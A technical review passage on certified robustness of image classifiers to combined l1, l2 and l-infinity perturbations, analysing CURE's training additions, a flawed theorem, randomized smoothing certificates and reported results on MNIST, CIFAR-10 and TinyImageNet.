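CURE computes SABR's loss, the IBP loss on a small box around an attacked image, once with an l-infinity attack and once with an l2 attack. Jiang and colleagues combine the two losses in three ways:

- CURE-Joint: (1 − α) times the l-infinity loss plus α times the l2 loss, with α = 0.5
- CURE-Max: for each image, the larger of the two losses
- CURE-Random: the l-infinity loss on a random half of each batch and the l2 loss on the other half

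These correspond to the average, maximum and random strategies, except that CURE-Random splits every batch instead of choosing one norm for it.

In CURE-Max, however, the two losses are not directly comparable. At (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), the l-infinity box extends 5.6 brightness steps in each direction, while the l2 box extends about a thousandth of a step. IBP overestimates the loss far more on the larger box. The l-infinity loss can therefore be higher even on images where the l2 attack is stronger, and CURE-Max then leaves out the l2 attack.

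The results fit this explanation. CURE-Max has l2 certificates for 19.5% of the images, compared with 34.0% for CURE-Joint, which always includes the l2 loss. At (2/255, 0.25, 0.5), where the l-infinity box extends only 0.2 brightness steps, CURE-Max does slightly better on l2, with 69.3% compared with 68.1%. The paper does not report how often each loss was the larger one, which would show whether the explanation is correct.

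### Bound alignment

Bound alignment is the main addition in CURE-Scratch, the version trained from scratch with every technique except fine-tuning. It applies the idea of logit pairing to interval bounds:

1. For each wrong class, compute the IBP upper bound on how far its logit can exceed the correct one, once for the l-infinity box and once for the l2 box.
2. Turn each list of bounds into a probability distribution with the softmax function.
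3. Select the images on which one norm's bounds are all zero or negative, meaning that IBP proves the answer correct on that norm's box.
4. On those images, add the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ.

The full loss is the CURE-Max loss plus η times the KL term, with η = 2 in most experiments.

In a two-class problem, suppose the wrong class's logit minus the correct one's is at most −2 on the l-infinity box and at most 0.5 on the l2 box. The softmax then gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 for l-infinity and 0.38 for l2, and the KL term is 0.55. Training can lower this term by improving the l2 bound, as intended, or by worsening the l-infinity bound, which only the CURE-Max loss discourages.

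The paper is inconsistent about which norm is used to select the images in step 3. The definition and the discussion of fine-tuning use r (l-infinity in CURE's losses), but the KL formula and the pseudocode use q (l2). The l-infinity reading fits the stated aim of preserving l-infinity robustness while the network learns l2 robustness. With l2, the selected images would be roughly those on which the l2 attack failed. Either way, IBP's proof covers only a small box, so a selected image is not necessarily certified for the whole ball.

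### Gradient projection and fine-tuning

Gradient projection mixes some ordinary training into the certified training. After the radii have reached their final values, each epoch has four steps:

1. Starting from the current weights θ, run one epoch of ordinary training and, separately, one epoch of certified training. Call the resulting weight changes g_n and g_c.
2. For each layer, compute the cosine of the angle between the two changes.
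3. If the cosine is positive, multiply the layer's part of g_n by it. If not, replace that part with zero. Call the result g_p.
4. Set the new weights to θ + β·g_p + (1 − β)·g_c, with β = 0.5.

For a layer with g_c = (2, 0) and g_n = (1, 1), the cosine is 0.71, so g_p is (0.71, 0.71) and the layer moves by (1.35, 0.35). If g_n is (−1, 1) instead, the cosine is negative and the layer moves by (1, 0), which is half the certified change g_c.

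In the second case, where ordinary training contributes nothing, the new weights are the average of the old weights and the certified ones, and this averaging might help on its own. A run that halves g_c without adding any part of g_n would isolate this effect, but Jiang and colleagues report no such run. For theoretical support, they cite the convergence argument in RAMP, which they say carries over almost unchanged.

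CURE-Finetune takes a network already trained for l-infinity robustness and continues training it with the bound alignment loss for 20% of the usual number of epochs. On CIFAR-10 at the larger budget, that is 36 epochs, compared with the three that Croce and Hein needed for adversarial fine-tuning.

### What the additions gain and what they cost

Jiang and colleagues tested the additions one after the other on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at (8/255, 0.5, 1.0). The first three rows of the table show this ablation, and the last two show other CURE variants. All figures are percentages, and every column except the first gives certified accuracy.

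| Network | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| + bound alignment | 50.2 | 33.8 | 25.4 | 27.9 | 23.6 |
| + gradient projection (CURE-Scratch) | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| CURE-Random | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 |

As intended, bound alignment raises union accuracy by 6.8 points (68 images) and hardly changes l-infinity accuracy. But CURE-Random reaches 24.0% union accuracy without alignment, with higher clean accuracy and less computation. If CURE-Max gives too little weight to the l2 attack for the reason given above, the KL term may help mainly by bringing the l2 loss back into training, which CURE-Random does by design. On MNIST at (0.3, 1.0, 2.0), alignment and projection together raise union accuracy from 46.5% to 70.5%, so there they may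 do more than restore the l2 loss.

The evidence for gradient projection is weaker. It raises union accuracy by 2.7 points, or 27 images, but the paper reports no repeated runs, and no row of the table has projection without alignment. Jiang and colleagues also find that CURE-Scratch is generally insensitive to β, which controls how much of the projected update is used. Since projection has no effect at β = 0, a real gain of 2.7 points would have to appear at small values of β. They chose η = 2 because it gave the best union accuracy at this same budget, and they mention no separate validation images, so the reported gain from alignment may also be slightly too high.

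On MNIST, the training times in seconds per epoch on one A40 graphics card were:

- l2 only: 82
- l-infinity only: 89
- CURE-Random: 101
- CURE-Max: 147
- CURE-Finetune: 148
- CURE-Scratch: 153
- CURE-Joint: 155

Gradient projection adds little to the training time. It lengthens an epoch by 4% on MNIST, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on TinyImageNet. A CIFAR-10 epoch takes 390 seconds before projection starts and 414 afterwards, so the full 180 epochs take about 20 hours. Fine-tuning would take about four hours at the same speed, plus the time to train the original l-infinity network.

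The loss of clean accuracy varies much more. The l-infinity network classified 51.8% of unaltered images correctly. CURE-Scratch scored 2.3 points lower and CURE-Finetune 11.6 points lower. Jiang and colleagues call the decrease from alignment and projection slight, which is true of the ablation but not of CURE-Finetune, the network with the best union accuracy. CURE-Finetune has union certificates for about 73% of the images it classifies correctly, against 53% for CURE-Scratch.

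### The l2 loss

SABR's small boxes suit the l-infinity ball, which is itself a box. For l2, the pseudocode moves the image along the gradient and rescales the total change to an l2 norm of eps-2 after every step. It then puts a box with a half-width of 0.00001 times eps-2 around the attacked image. (The printed formula for the loss instead lets the attack search an l-infinity ball with a radius of almost eps-2. At 0.5, that ball contains a uniform grey image for every input, so the pseudocode is presumably what they ran.)

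At eps-2 = 0.5, the half-width is 0.000005. With a box this small, the network should be about as hard to certify as an adversarially trained one. Jiang and colleagues report the opposite, with these l2 certified accuracies in percent:

| Training | MNIST, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their l2 method | 94.5 | 71.2 | 56.6 |
| PGD training | 74.3 | 23.3 | 10.2 |

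Several differences between the two kinds of training could explain the gap:

- The box may not stay small. The CURE networks have seven layers, and growth by a factor of 10 in each, the low end of what Müller and colleagues measured for most layers, would turn 0.000005 into 50. The ReLUs reverse some of this growth, but the box could still affect the loss, especially early in training. The network would then learn to limit the growth, which also makes verification easier.
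- The pseudocode for every CURE variant adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Smaller weights tend to leave fewer ReLUs undecided. The list of hyperparameters does not include the strength of this penalty.
- The training uses an initialization and a warm-up regularizer that Shi and colleagues designed for IBP, and it raises the radii gradually.

The paper does not say whether the PGD baseline shared any of this or how many attack steps it used. The two training procedures compared in the table may therefore differ in much more than the box.

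Jiang and colleagues come close to answering this with an experiment that tries several box sizes at radius 0.5, including zero, which removes the box and leaves everything else in place. However, they show the results only in a plot, without stating the accuracy at size zero. If that accuracy is near 56.6%, the other parts of the training explain the gap, and if it is near 10%, the box does. Both networks' accuracy under l2 attacks would also show how much of the gap comes from robustness and how much from how easily the verifier can prove it.

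### No loss for l1

All the CURE variants train only on l-infinity and l2, although the union they are tested on includes an l1 ball. Jiang and colleagues explain that certified training for l1 would take substantial extra engineering and involve looser bounds, more computation and less mature verification tools.

MMR-Universal also leaves out one norm, but that norm is l2, which lies between the two it trains on, l1 and l-infinity. The hull argument does not justify leaving out l1. For example, an affine classifier might rely on a single input value, with a weight of 1 and a margin of 0.75. At radii (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), the l-infinity attacker can lower the margin by 0.03 and the l2 attacker by 0.5, so both fail. The l1 attacker can lower it by 1 and succeeds if the input value has room to change that much. To cover l1 without training on it, the l2 radius would have to be as large as the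 l1 radius, but in CURE's budgets it is half as large.

On CIFAR-10 this hardly matters, because l1 accuracy is higher than l2 accuracy for every CURE network. On MNIST at (0.3, 1.0, 2.0), however, every CURE network has its lowest accuracy under l1. CURE-Scratch is certified for l1 on 71.5% of the images and for the union on 70.5%, so its union accuracy can't rise by more than one percentage point unless its l1 accuracy also rises.

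### What Theorem 4.2 proves

Jiang and colleagues derive bound alignment from their Theorem 4.2, which they state for two classes and two norms, q and r:

union error − R_r* ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R_φ* ) + average of [ φ(d_r · d_q / λ) if d_r ≤ 0, otherwise 0 ]

R_r* is the lowest error any classifier can reach in the r-ball. The function φ is a surrogate loss, such as the hinge or logistic loss, that training can minimize in place of the error count. R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, and R_φ* is its lowest possible value. The function ψ converts excess error into excess surrogate loss. The numbers d_r and d_q are the IBP upper bounds on how far the wrong logit can exceed the correct one in each ball, so a negative value is a certificate for that ball. λ can be any positive number.

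The theorem is false as stated, and a one-dimensional example is enough to show it. Let the input be 1 or −1, each with probability 1/2, and let the label be +1 for the first and −1 for the second. All lp norms are the same in one dimension, so let both balls have radius 0.5. The sign of the input is then a perfectly robust classifier, and R_r* is zero.

Now take a network whose output is 1 at the input 1 but −1 at 0.6, with the signs reversed on the negative side. Let φ be the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), for which ψ(t) = t. Then:

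- The union error is 100%, because the attacker can move 1 to 0.6 and −1 to −0.6.
- The surrogate loss on both unaltered inputs is zero, so the first term on the right is zero.
- The network is robust at neither input, so IBP certifies neither. Both values of d_r are positive, and the second term is zero as well.

The theorem would therefore require 100% to be at most zero.

The mistake is in the first step of the proof, which applies a result by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe to the error under attack. That result bounds a classifier's ordinary excess error by its excess surrogate loss, but a low loss on unaltered inputs does not guarantee that the classifier is correct at the points around them. The proof follows an argument by Zhang and colleagues about accuracy and robustness, where the step is valid because the corresponding term is the ordinary error.

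The last step has a separate flaw, which is that it drops every image without an IBP certificate in the r-ball, even though such an image may still be robust there. On the original two-input network, with margin h1 + h2 − 1, the input (1, 0) is robust at an l-infinity radius of 0.3, but the IBP bound on the margin is −0.2. An l2 attacker with a radius of 0.6 can move the input to (0.4, 0), where the network is wrong. The alignment error should count this image because it is robust in one ball but not the other, yet the image adds nothing to the bound.

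Counting missing certificates instead of errors repairs both steps. If φ never increases and φ(0) is at least 1, then

share of images without a union certificate ≤ average of φ(−d_r) + average of [ φ(d_r · d_q / λ) if d_r < 0, otherwise 0 ]

An image with no certificate for r adds at least 1 to the first average. An image with a certificate for r but none for q has d_r · d_q ≤ 0, so it adds at least 1 to the second average. If φ is the logistic loss divided by ln 2, so that φ(0) = 1, the first average is the IBP loss divided by ln 2. The bound requires IBP on the whole balls, so it does not apply to the small boxes that CURE uses in training.

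The repaired bound supports part of the method. It suggests training on the IBP loss for the norm under which fewer images are certified, and adding a penalty on images certified under that norm but not the other. If l-infinity is the norm used to select images, bound alignment acts on roughly this group.

But it gives no reason to make the two sets of bounds similar. The second average is much smaller for bounds of −1 and −5, whose product is 5, than for bounds of −0.1 and −0.1, whose product is only 0.01. The KL term nevertheless favours the equal bounds. The larger of the two IBP losses, which is the CURE-Max loss when the boxes cover the whole balls, also bounds the share of missing union certificates without any alignment term. The case for bound alignment therefore rests on the experiments.

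## Probabilistic certificates for several norms: randomized smoothing

MMR-Universal and CURE both change the network so that a verifier can bound its outputs. Randomized smoothing instead builds a new classifier around an existing network and doesn't need such bounds. A single estimate then gives certificates in l1, l2 and l-infinity, but each certificate has a small, known probability of being wrong.

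### From noisy copies to a radius

The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the original network, called the base classifier, predicts most often on copies of the image with random noise added. The usual noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ on every input value. Nobody can compute the exact vote shares for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimate them:

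1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true vote share. The bound is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the candidate with the l2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 84,500 of the 100,000 copies as a cat. The lower bound p is then 84.1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.0, and R is 0.5.

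The formula for R comes from a worst case. Changing the image by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all base classifiers with vote share p, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which reaches 1/2 when ‖δ‖₂ = R. The bound holds for any base classifier, whatever the network's size or architecture.

Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers had clean accuracies of 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

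### One l2 radius, three norms

By the same geometry as the enclosing l2 ball, an l2 radius R also gives:

- an l1 radius of R
- an l-infinity radius of R/√d

For R = 0.5, the l-infinity radius is about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.33/255 on ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

No method can improve on these conversions using the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every change outside the l2 ball, some base classifier with the same vote shares would make the smoothed classifier fail. Such changes include moving one value by slightly more than R, or every value by slightly more than R/√d.

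A smoothed classifier therefore has a union certificate if R is at least the radius of the enclosing l2 ball, which is 0.5 for (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) and 1.74 for (8/255, 0.5, 1.0). All three certificates use the same bound p, so the probability that any of them fails is still at most 0.001.

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* that with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, about 40% of CIFAR-10 images have an l1 radius of at least 0.5. With Gaussian noise the l2 radius is the same, so these images have union certificates at CURE's smaller budget. The best CURE network reaches 61.2% at that budget, though the 40% comes from the basic training method of 2019.

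For the larger budget, at σ = 1, the base classifier must classify 95.9% of the noisy copies correctly, even though the noise has a standard deviation equal to the full brightness range. Nandi and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 45.9% at that noise level, and union accuracy cannot exceed that figure.

Certifying a larger region requires more information than the vote share. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also estimates how steeply the vote share changes around the image. The certified region is then narrowest in the direction where the vote share falls fastest. An l2 attacker can move in that direction, so the l2 radius hardly improves. An l1 attacker does best by changing a single value. If the slope depends on many pixels, such a change is poorly aligned with that direction, so the l1 radius grows considerably.

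The l-infinity radius could grow too, but computing the larger radius requires the sum of the absolute slopes over all input values, and the number of samples needed to estimate this sum grows with d. In practice, Mohapatra and colleagues still use R/√d, although they show a small gain on CIFAR-10 with 4 million samples per image. All their certificates apply to the same Gaussian-smoothed classifier, so Nandi and colleagues are wrong to describe smoothing certificates for more than one norm as unexplored before their own work. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a different kind of extra information, the Lipschitz continuity of the base classifier.

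### Noise shaped to the norm

Other noise distributions give larger radii in some norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) explains why geometrically. Suppose the noise on each input value is uniform between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube. Changing the image shifts the cube, and the vote share can fall by at most the fraction of the cube that no longer overlaps the original.

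Moving one value by r shifts the cube along one axis and takes a fraction r/(2λ) of it out of the overlap. Dividing the same l1 change among several values never takes out more. The vote share therefore stays above 1/2 within

l1 radius = 2λ · (p − 1/2)

With a standard deviation of 0.5, λ is 0.87. In the example above, p = 84.1% would give an l1 radius of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for Gaussian noise.

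Uniform noise gives poor l2 certificates. An l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by only 0.009, but it shifts the cube of noise along all 3,072 axes. The original and shifted cubes share only about a ten-millionth of their volume, and the certified l2 radius shrinks to about 0.01. Gaussian noise is spherically symmetric, so a shift of a given l2 length has the same effect in every direction.

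For l1, Yang and colleagues find that cube-shaped noise is best for images that the smoothed classifier only just gets right. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise certified 59% of the images at an l1 radius of 1 and 18% at a radius of 4. Laplace noise, the previous best, certified 39% and 3%. These figures can't be combined into a union accuracy because each is the best over several noise levels, so figures at different radii may come from different classifiers.

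The best noise shape for l-infinity is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from, but a sphere comes close in high dimensions. Yang and colleagues prove that for any noise distribution that still allows some classifier to tell apart any two inputs at l-infinity distance 1 or more, the vote share alone can guarantee only l-infinity radii of order 1/√d.

This condition includes pairs of images that differ in a single value, which an image classifier rarely needs to distinguish. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images remain recognizable under more noise. If doubling the width and height allows σ to double, √d also doubles, so the l-infinity radius stays the same.

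### Combining Gaussian and uniform certificates

Nandi and colleagues smooth the same base classifier twice, once with Gaussian and once with uniform noise, and combine the results:

| The two smoothed classifiers | Combined answer | Radius in each norm |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a class | That class | The larger of the two |
| One abstains | The other's class | The other's radius |
| Disagree, or both abstain | Abstain | 0 |

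The base classifier is trained on inputs perturbed by the sum of Gaussian and uniform noise. Extreme values are rarer under this summed noise than under Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. Two KL regularization terms in the loss penalize the classifier when its output under the summed noise differs from its output under Gaussian or uniform noise alone.

The next table gives their results on the CIFAR-10 test set as average certified radii, with misclassified images counted as zero. The comparison method is Gaussian smoothing with Jeong and Shin's consistency regularizer, which trains the network to give similar outputs on different noisy copies of the same image.

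| Clean accuracy, roughly | Jeong and Shin, l1 and l2 | Combined, l1 | Combined, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.769 |
| 60% | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| 71% | 0.648 | 0.666 | 0.637 |
| 75% | 0.545 | 0.577 | 0.556 |

The l1 gains depend on the combination rule, and the combined certificates do not all concern the same classifier. Suppose both smoothed classifiers answer "cat", with l1 radii of 0.8 for uniform noise and 0.3 for Gaussian noise. The rule reports 0.8. An attacker then makes an l1 change of 0.79:

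- The Gaussian classifier is outside its own radius and may answer "dog". If the uniform classifier still answers "cat", the combination abstains.
- Alternatively, the uniform classifier's share of votes for "cat" may be so close to one half that sampling cannot confirm a majority, so it abstains. The combination then answers "dog".

In the second case, the combined answer is wrong inside the certified radius, although both vote counts were accurate. Cohen and colleagues had already warned that attackers can force a smoothed classifier to abstain in this way. The base classifier can behave quite differently under the two kinds of noise, because nearly every Gaussian copy of a CIFAR-10 image has some values the uniform noise could not produce.

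Abstaining whenever either classifier abstains would prevent the wrong answer, but union robustness requires the correct answer throughout the union. Both classifiers would have to be correct there, so the combined radius in each norm would be the smaller of their two radii. In l2 that is the uniform classifier's radius of roughly 0.01, which makes the combination worse than Gaussian smoothing alone.

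The Gaussian certificates remain valid for the Gaussian-smoothed classifier. At the 60% level, this classifier has an average radius of 0.742 in both l1 and l2 at a clean accuracy of 59.3%. Jeong and Shin's method has an average radius of 0.734 at 60.5%, so the improvement is small at best.

The comparison does not include uniform smoothing alone. In a separate test, Nandi and colleagues report that it reaches an average l1 radius of 0.967, far above the combination's 0.577, at a clean accuracy of 75.2%. They do not report l-infinity results or union certified accuracy.

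### How failure probabilities add up

If a guarantee needs several certificates from separate samples, their failure probabilities add up. If two certificates fail with probabilities of at most α and β, both hold with probability at least 1 − α − β. This holds even if the failures are correlated, as Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) point out for their own pair of certificates in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

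A union guarantee from two separately sampled certificates at α = 0.001 can therefore fail with probability up to 0.002. Running each at α = 0.0005 keeps the total at 0.001 and, in the cat example, shortens the radius by about 0.0005. The failure probability applies to each image separately, so at α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images may have up to ten wrong certificates on average.

Sun and colleagues use their two certificates in a method that chooses a noise level for each image. One smoothed network picks the noise level, and a second classifies the image with it. The first certificate guarantees that the noise level stays the same near the image, the second guarantees that the class does, and the final radius is the smaller of their two radii. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image, the method improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6% in relative terms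 at an l2 radius of 0.5.

The first network can also choose among several specialist classifiers. But for a union guarantee, the choice would have to stay the same under every l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbation within the budget, so the chosen specialist would still need to be robust in all three norms.

### Any noise and any norm

Each new pair of noise distribution and norm normally requires its own derivation. Hong, Wang and Hong (2022), in *UniCR*, replace the derivation with a numerical search that works for any continuous noise distribution and any lp norm:

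1. Estimate bounds on the vote shares of the two leading classes from noisy copies.
2. Take a candidate change δ and scale it up or down until it lies on the boundary of the region where the vote shares guarantee the answer.
3. Try other directions, using an algorithm called particle swarm optimization, to find the boundary point with the smallest lp norm.
4. Report that norm as the certified radius.

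All the balls found this way lie inside one region, so for a fixed noise distribution, the certificates for different norms apply to the same smoothed classifier. The search takes less than ten seconds per image.

However, the result is an approximation. If the search misses the nearest boundary point, the reported radius is too large, and the certificate claims more robustness than has been proved. Hong and colleagues reduce this risk by starting the search from symmetric positions chosen for each norm. Their radii closely match the exact formulas where these are known, but there is no comparable check for noise without such a formula.

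UniCR can also search for the best noise distribution for each image. The certificate then applies to the deployed system only if the system would select the same distribution for every input in the certified region, which is the condition Sun and colleagues certify.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses noise whose strength, σ, can differ between input values. With Gaussian noise, this stretches the certified ball into an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's l1 and l2 radii depend on the smallest σ, while its l-infinity radius depends on all of them. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 on half the values would increase the l-infinity radius by 37% at the same vote share and leave the other two radii unchanged.

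### What smoothing costs

Jiang and colleagues argue that randomized smoothing requires too much computation for real-world applications. Their objection is reasonable for prediction, because an ordinary network classifies an image in one pass, while a smoothed classifier needs a pass for every noisy copy. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1% but needed a hundred times as many passes. Whether this is practical depends on the application.

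The objection is weaker for certification. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network, or about 42 hours for the full test set on one graphics card from 2018. Alpha-beta-CROWN can take far longer on much smaller networks, up to the limit of 1,000 seconds per image that Kaulen and colleagues set. The hardware and guarantees differ, so these times show only that deterministic verification is not always faster. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes more efficient proxy certificates for smoothing. Their guarantees are marginal, which usually means that they hold on average over inputs instead of for each one.

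Smoothing has also worked on larger images than those used to test CURE, whose largest test set, TinyImageNet, has images of 64 by 64 pixels. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 full-resolution ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 0.5. But Lipschitz-constrained networks such as LipNeXt now scale to large models too. Their l2 certificates convert to l1 and l-infinity in the same way, without a failure probability or thousands of noisy copies.

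## Measured results across datasets and budgets

Most deterministic measurements of union robustness come from the papers that introduced MMR-Universal and CURE. Both cover MNIST and CIFAR-10, but with different radii, verifiers and networks.

### How to measure a union score

A full evaluation has five steps:

1. Fix the budget and a set of test images.
2. Classify the unaltered images. A wrong answer counts as a failure in every norm.
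3. Run a verifier on each remaining image, once per norm.
4. Count the images with a certificate in every norm. Their share is the union certified accuracy.
5. Attack the same images in every norm and count those on which no attack succeeded. Their share is an upper limit on the true union accuracy.

An evaluator who needs only the union score can stop checking an image at the first norm for which the verifier fails to certify it. The l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network at (8/255, 0.5, 1.0) classifies about 518 of 1,000 images correctly, so checking all three norms takes about 1,554 verifier runs. Checking l1 first cuts this to about 600, because only 38 images pass and need further checks. However, stopping early doesn't measure accuracy separately for each norm, so it doesn't show which norm is weakest.

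*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* includes all five steps. Croce and Hein ran PGD and FAB in every norm, each with 100 iterations and 10 restarts, and added the Linear Region Attack for l2 and the exact solver for l-infinity. The union tables of Jiang and colleagues stop at step 4, which leaves clean accuracy as the only upper limit. The true union accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 29.3% to 40.2% for CURE-Finetune at (8/255, 0.5, 1.0), and from 26.3% to 49.5% for CURE-Scratch. Jiang and colleagues also give no time limit per image in their appendix on certification, so an image may lack a certificate because the problem is hard or because the time limit was short.

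### The budgets

Both papers took their l-infinity and l2 radii from earlier work on single norms. For l1, Croce and Hein chose a radius that puts the l2 ball inside the hull, as described above. In CURE's budgets, the l1 radius is always twice the l2 radius.

| Dataset | Method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | l2 radius inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | MMR-Universal | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.316 |
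| Traffic signs | MMR-Universal | 4/255 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.217 |
| CIFAR-10 | MMR-Universal | 2/255 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| MNIST, smaller | CURE | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.316 |
| MNIST, larger | CURE | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-10 (smaller), CIFAR-100 | CURE | 2/255 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | CURE | 8/255 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.177 |
| TinyImageNet | CURE | 1/255 | 36/255 | 72/255 | 0.033 |

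The required l2 ball fits inside the hull in every MMR-Universal budget but in none of CURE's. In CURE's TinyImageNet budget, the required l2 radius of 0.141 is more than four times the radius of the largest l2 ball inside the hull. Each paper's budgets therefore suit its own training method, since MMR-Universal relies on the hull for l2 and CURE has no l1 loss.

### MMR-Universal: certificates and attacks together

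The next table compares MMR-Universal with a network that Croce and Hein trained adversarially, always using the strongest of an l1, an l2 and an l-infinity attack. All figures are accuracies in percent. Clean accuracy covers the whole test set, and the other two columns cover its first 1,000 images.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Certified for the union | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
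| MNIST | MMR-Universal | 97.0 | 79.2 | 87.6 |
| | three attacks | 99.2 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MMR-Universal | 81.4 | 47.1 | 56.5 |
| | three attacks | 85.9 | 0.0 | 70.4 |
| Traffic signs | MMR-Universal | 84.0 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| | three attacks | 91.2 | 0.0 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | MMR-Universal | 53.0 | 35.4 | 36.2 |
| | three attacks | 64.6 | 0.0 | 42.9 |

Croce and Hein report the same results as errors, with upper limits on the union error of 20.8%, 52.9%, 52.4% and 64.6%.

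On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the two limits for MMR-Universal are 0.8 points apart, or eight images, so a better verifier or attack could not change those results much. On MNIST, the limits are 8.4 points apart, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from l1. The l1 attacks succeeded on 6.4% of the images, but the verifier could not certify 20.8% against l1. The l-infinity error is known to be exactly 12.4%, so a better l1 verifier could raise the union certified accuracy to 87.6% at most. Fashion-MNIST has the same problem, with l1 attacks succeeding on 25.0% of the images and l1 certificates missing for 52.4%.

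The adversarially trained network withstood the attacks on more images than MMR-Universal on every dataset, with a lead of at least 7.5 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Attack results give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the true figures may be lower. On CIFAR-10, the upper bounds are 42.9% for the adversarially trained network and 36.2% for MMR-Universal. Training for provable robustness may well have reduced MMR-Universal's actual robustness.

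Traffic signs are the only dataset where the certificates prove an advantage over single-norm training. MMR-Universal has union certificates for 47.6% of the images, while the best single-norm network withstood the attacks on 42.4%. Stronger attacks could only lower the second figure, so this ranking doesn't depend on how good the verifier was.

### CURE's headline figures

Jiang and colleagues give three headline figures for CURE in the published abstract: 10.6% for TinyImageNet, 25.8% for CIFAR-10 and 32.0% for MNIST. They write that union robustness improves "to" these values, but the word should be "by". These figures are gains in percentage points over a network trained with SABR for l-infinity alone:

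| Dataset and budget | l-infinity training, union (%) | Best CURE network, union (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1, 0.5, 1.0) | 94.9 | 97.5 (Scratch) | 2.6 |
| MNIST (0.3, 1.0, 2.0) | 38.5 | 70.5 (Scratch) | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) | 60.3 | 61.2 (Scratch) | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255, 0.5, 1.0) | 3.5 | 29.3 (Finetune) | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) | 14.8 | 30.4 (Scratch) | 15.6 |
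| TinyImageNet (1/255, 36/255, 72/255) | 12.9 | 23.5 (Random) | 10.6 |

Read literally, the abstract undersells the results on MNIST, where the best network reaches 70.5%, not 32.0%.

Three different CURE variants produced the three headline gains. On TinyImageNet, the best variant is CURE-Random, which simply trains half of each batch on each norm, so bound alignment and gradient projection did not contribute to that gain. For a reader who wants to use one method, a single variant's results across all datasets are more useful than the headline gains.

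The published MNIST results at (0.3, 1.0, 2.0) probably contain a copying error. The rows for CURE-Joint and CURE-Random are identical, which is unlikely for two networks trained with different losses. In the first version of the paper, the two rows differed in every column, with union accuracies of 75.7% and 77.0%. At least one of the published rows is therefore probably wrong, but this does not affect the headline gain, which comes from CURE-Scratch.

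### How adding l1 raised the gains

The first version, by Jiang and Singh, reported smaller gains. It defined the union with only two balls, l-infinity and l2. Its figures of 22.8, 23.9 and 8.0 points follow from its own table in the same way as the later ones:

| Dataset | l-infinity training, two norms → three | Best CURE network, two norms → three | Gain, two norms → three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, larger budget | 62.9 → 38.5 | 85.7 → 70.5 | 22.8 → 32.0 |
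| CIFAR-10, larger budget | 5.4 → 3.5 | 29.3 → 29.3 | 23.9 → 25.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 16.1 → 12.9 | 24.1 → 23.5 | 8.0 → 10.6 |

Every gain in the table is larger in the later version, even though no union accuracy is higher, because the l-infinity networks lost more union accuracy than the best CURE networks did. The larger gains therefore do not mean that CURE's networks became more robust.

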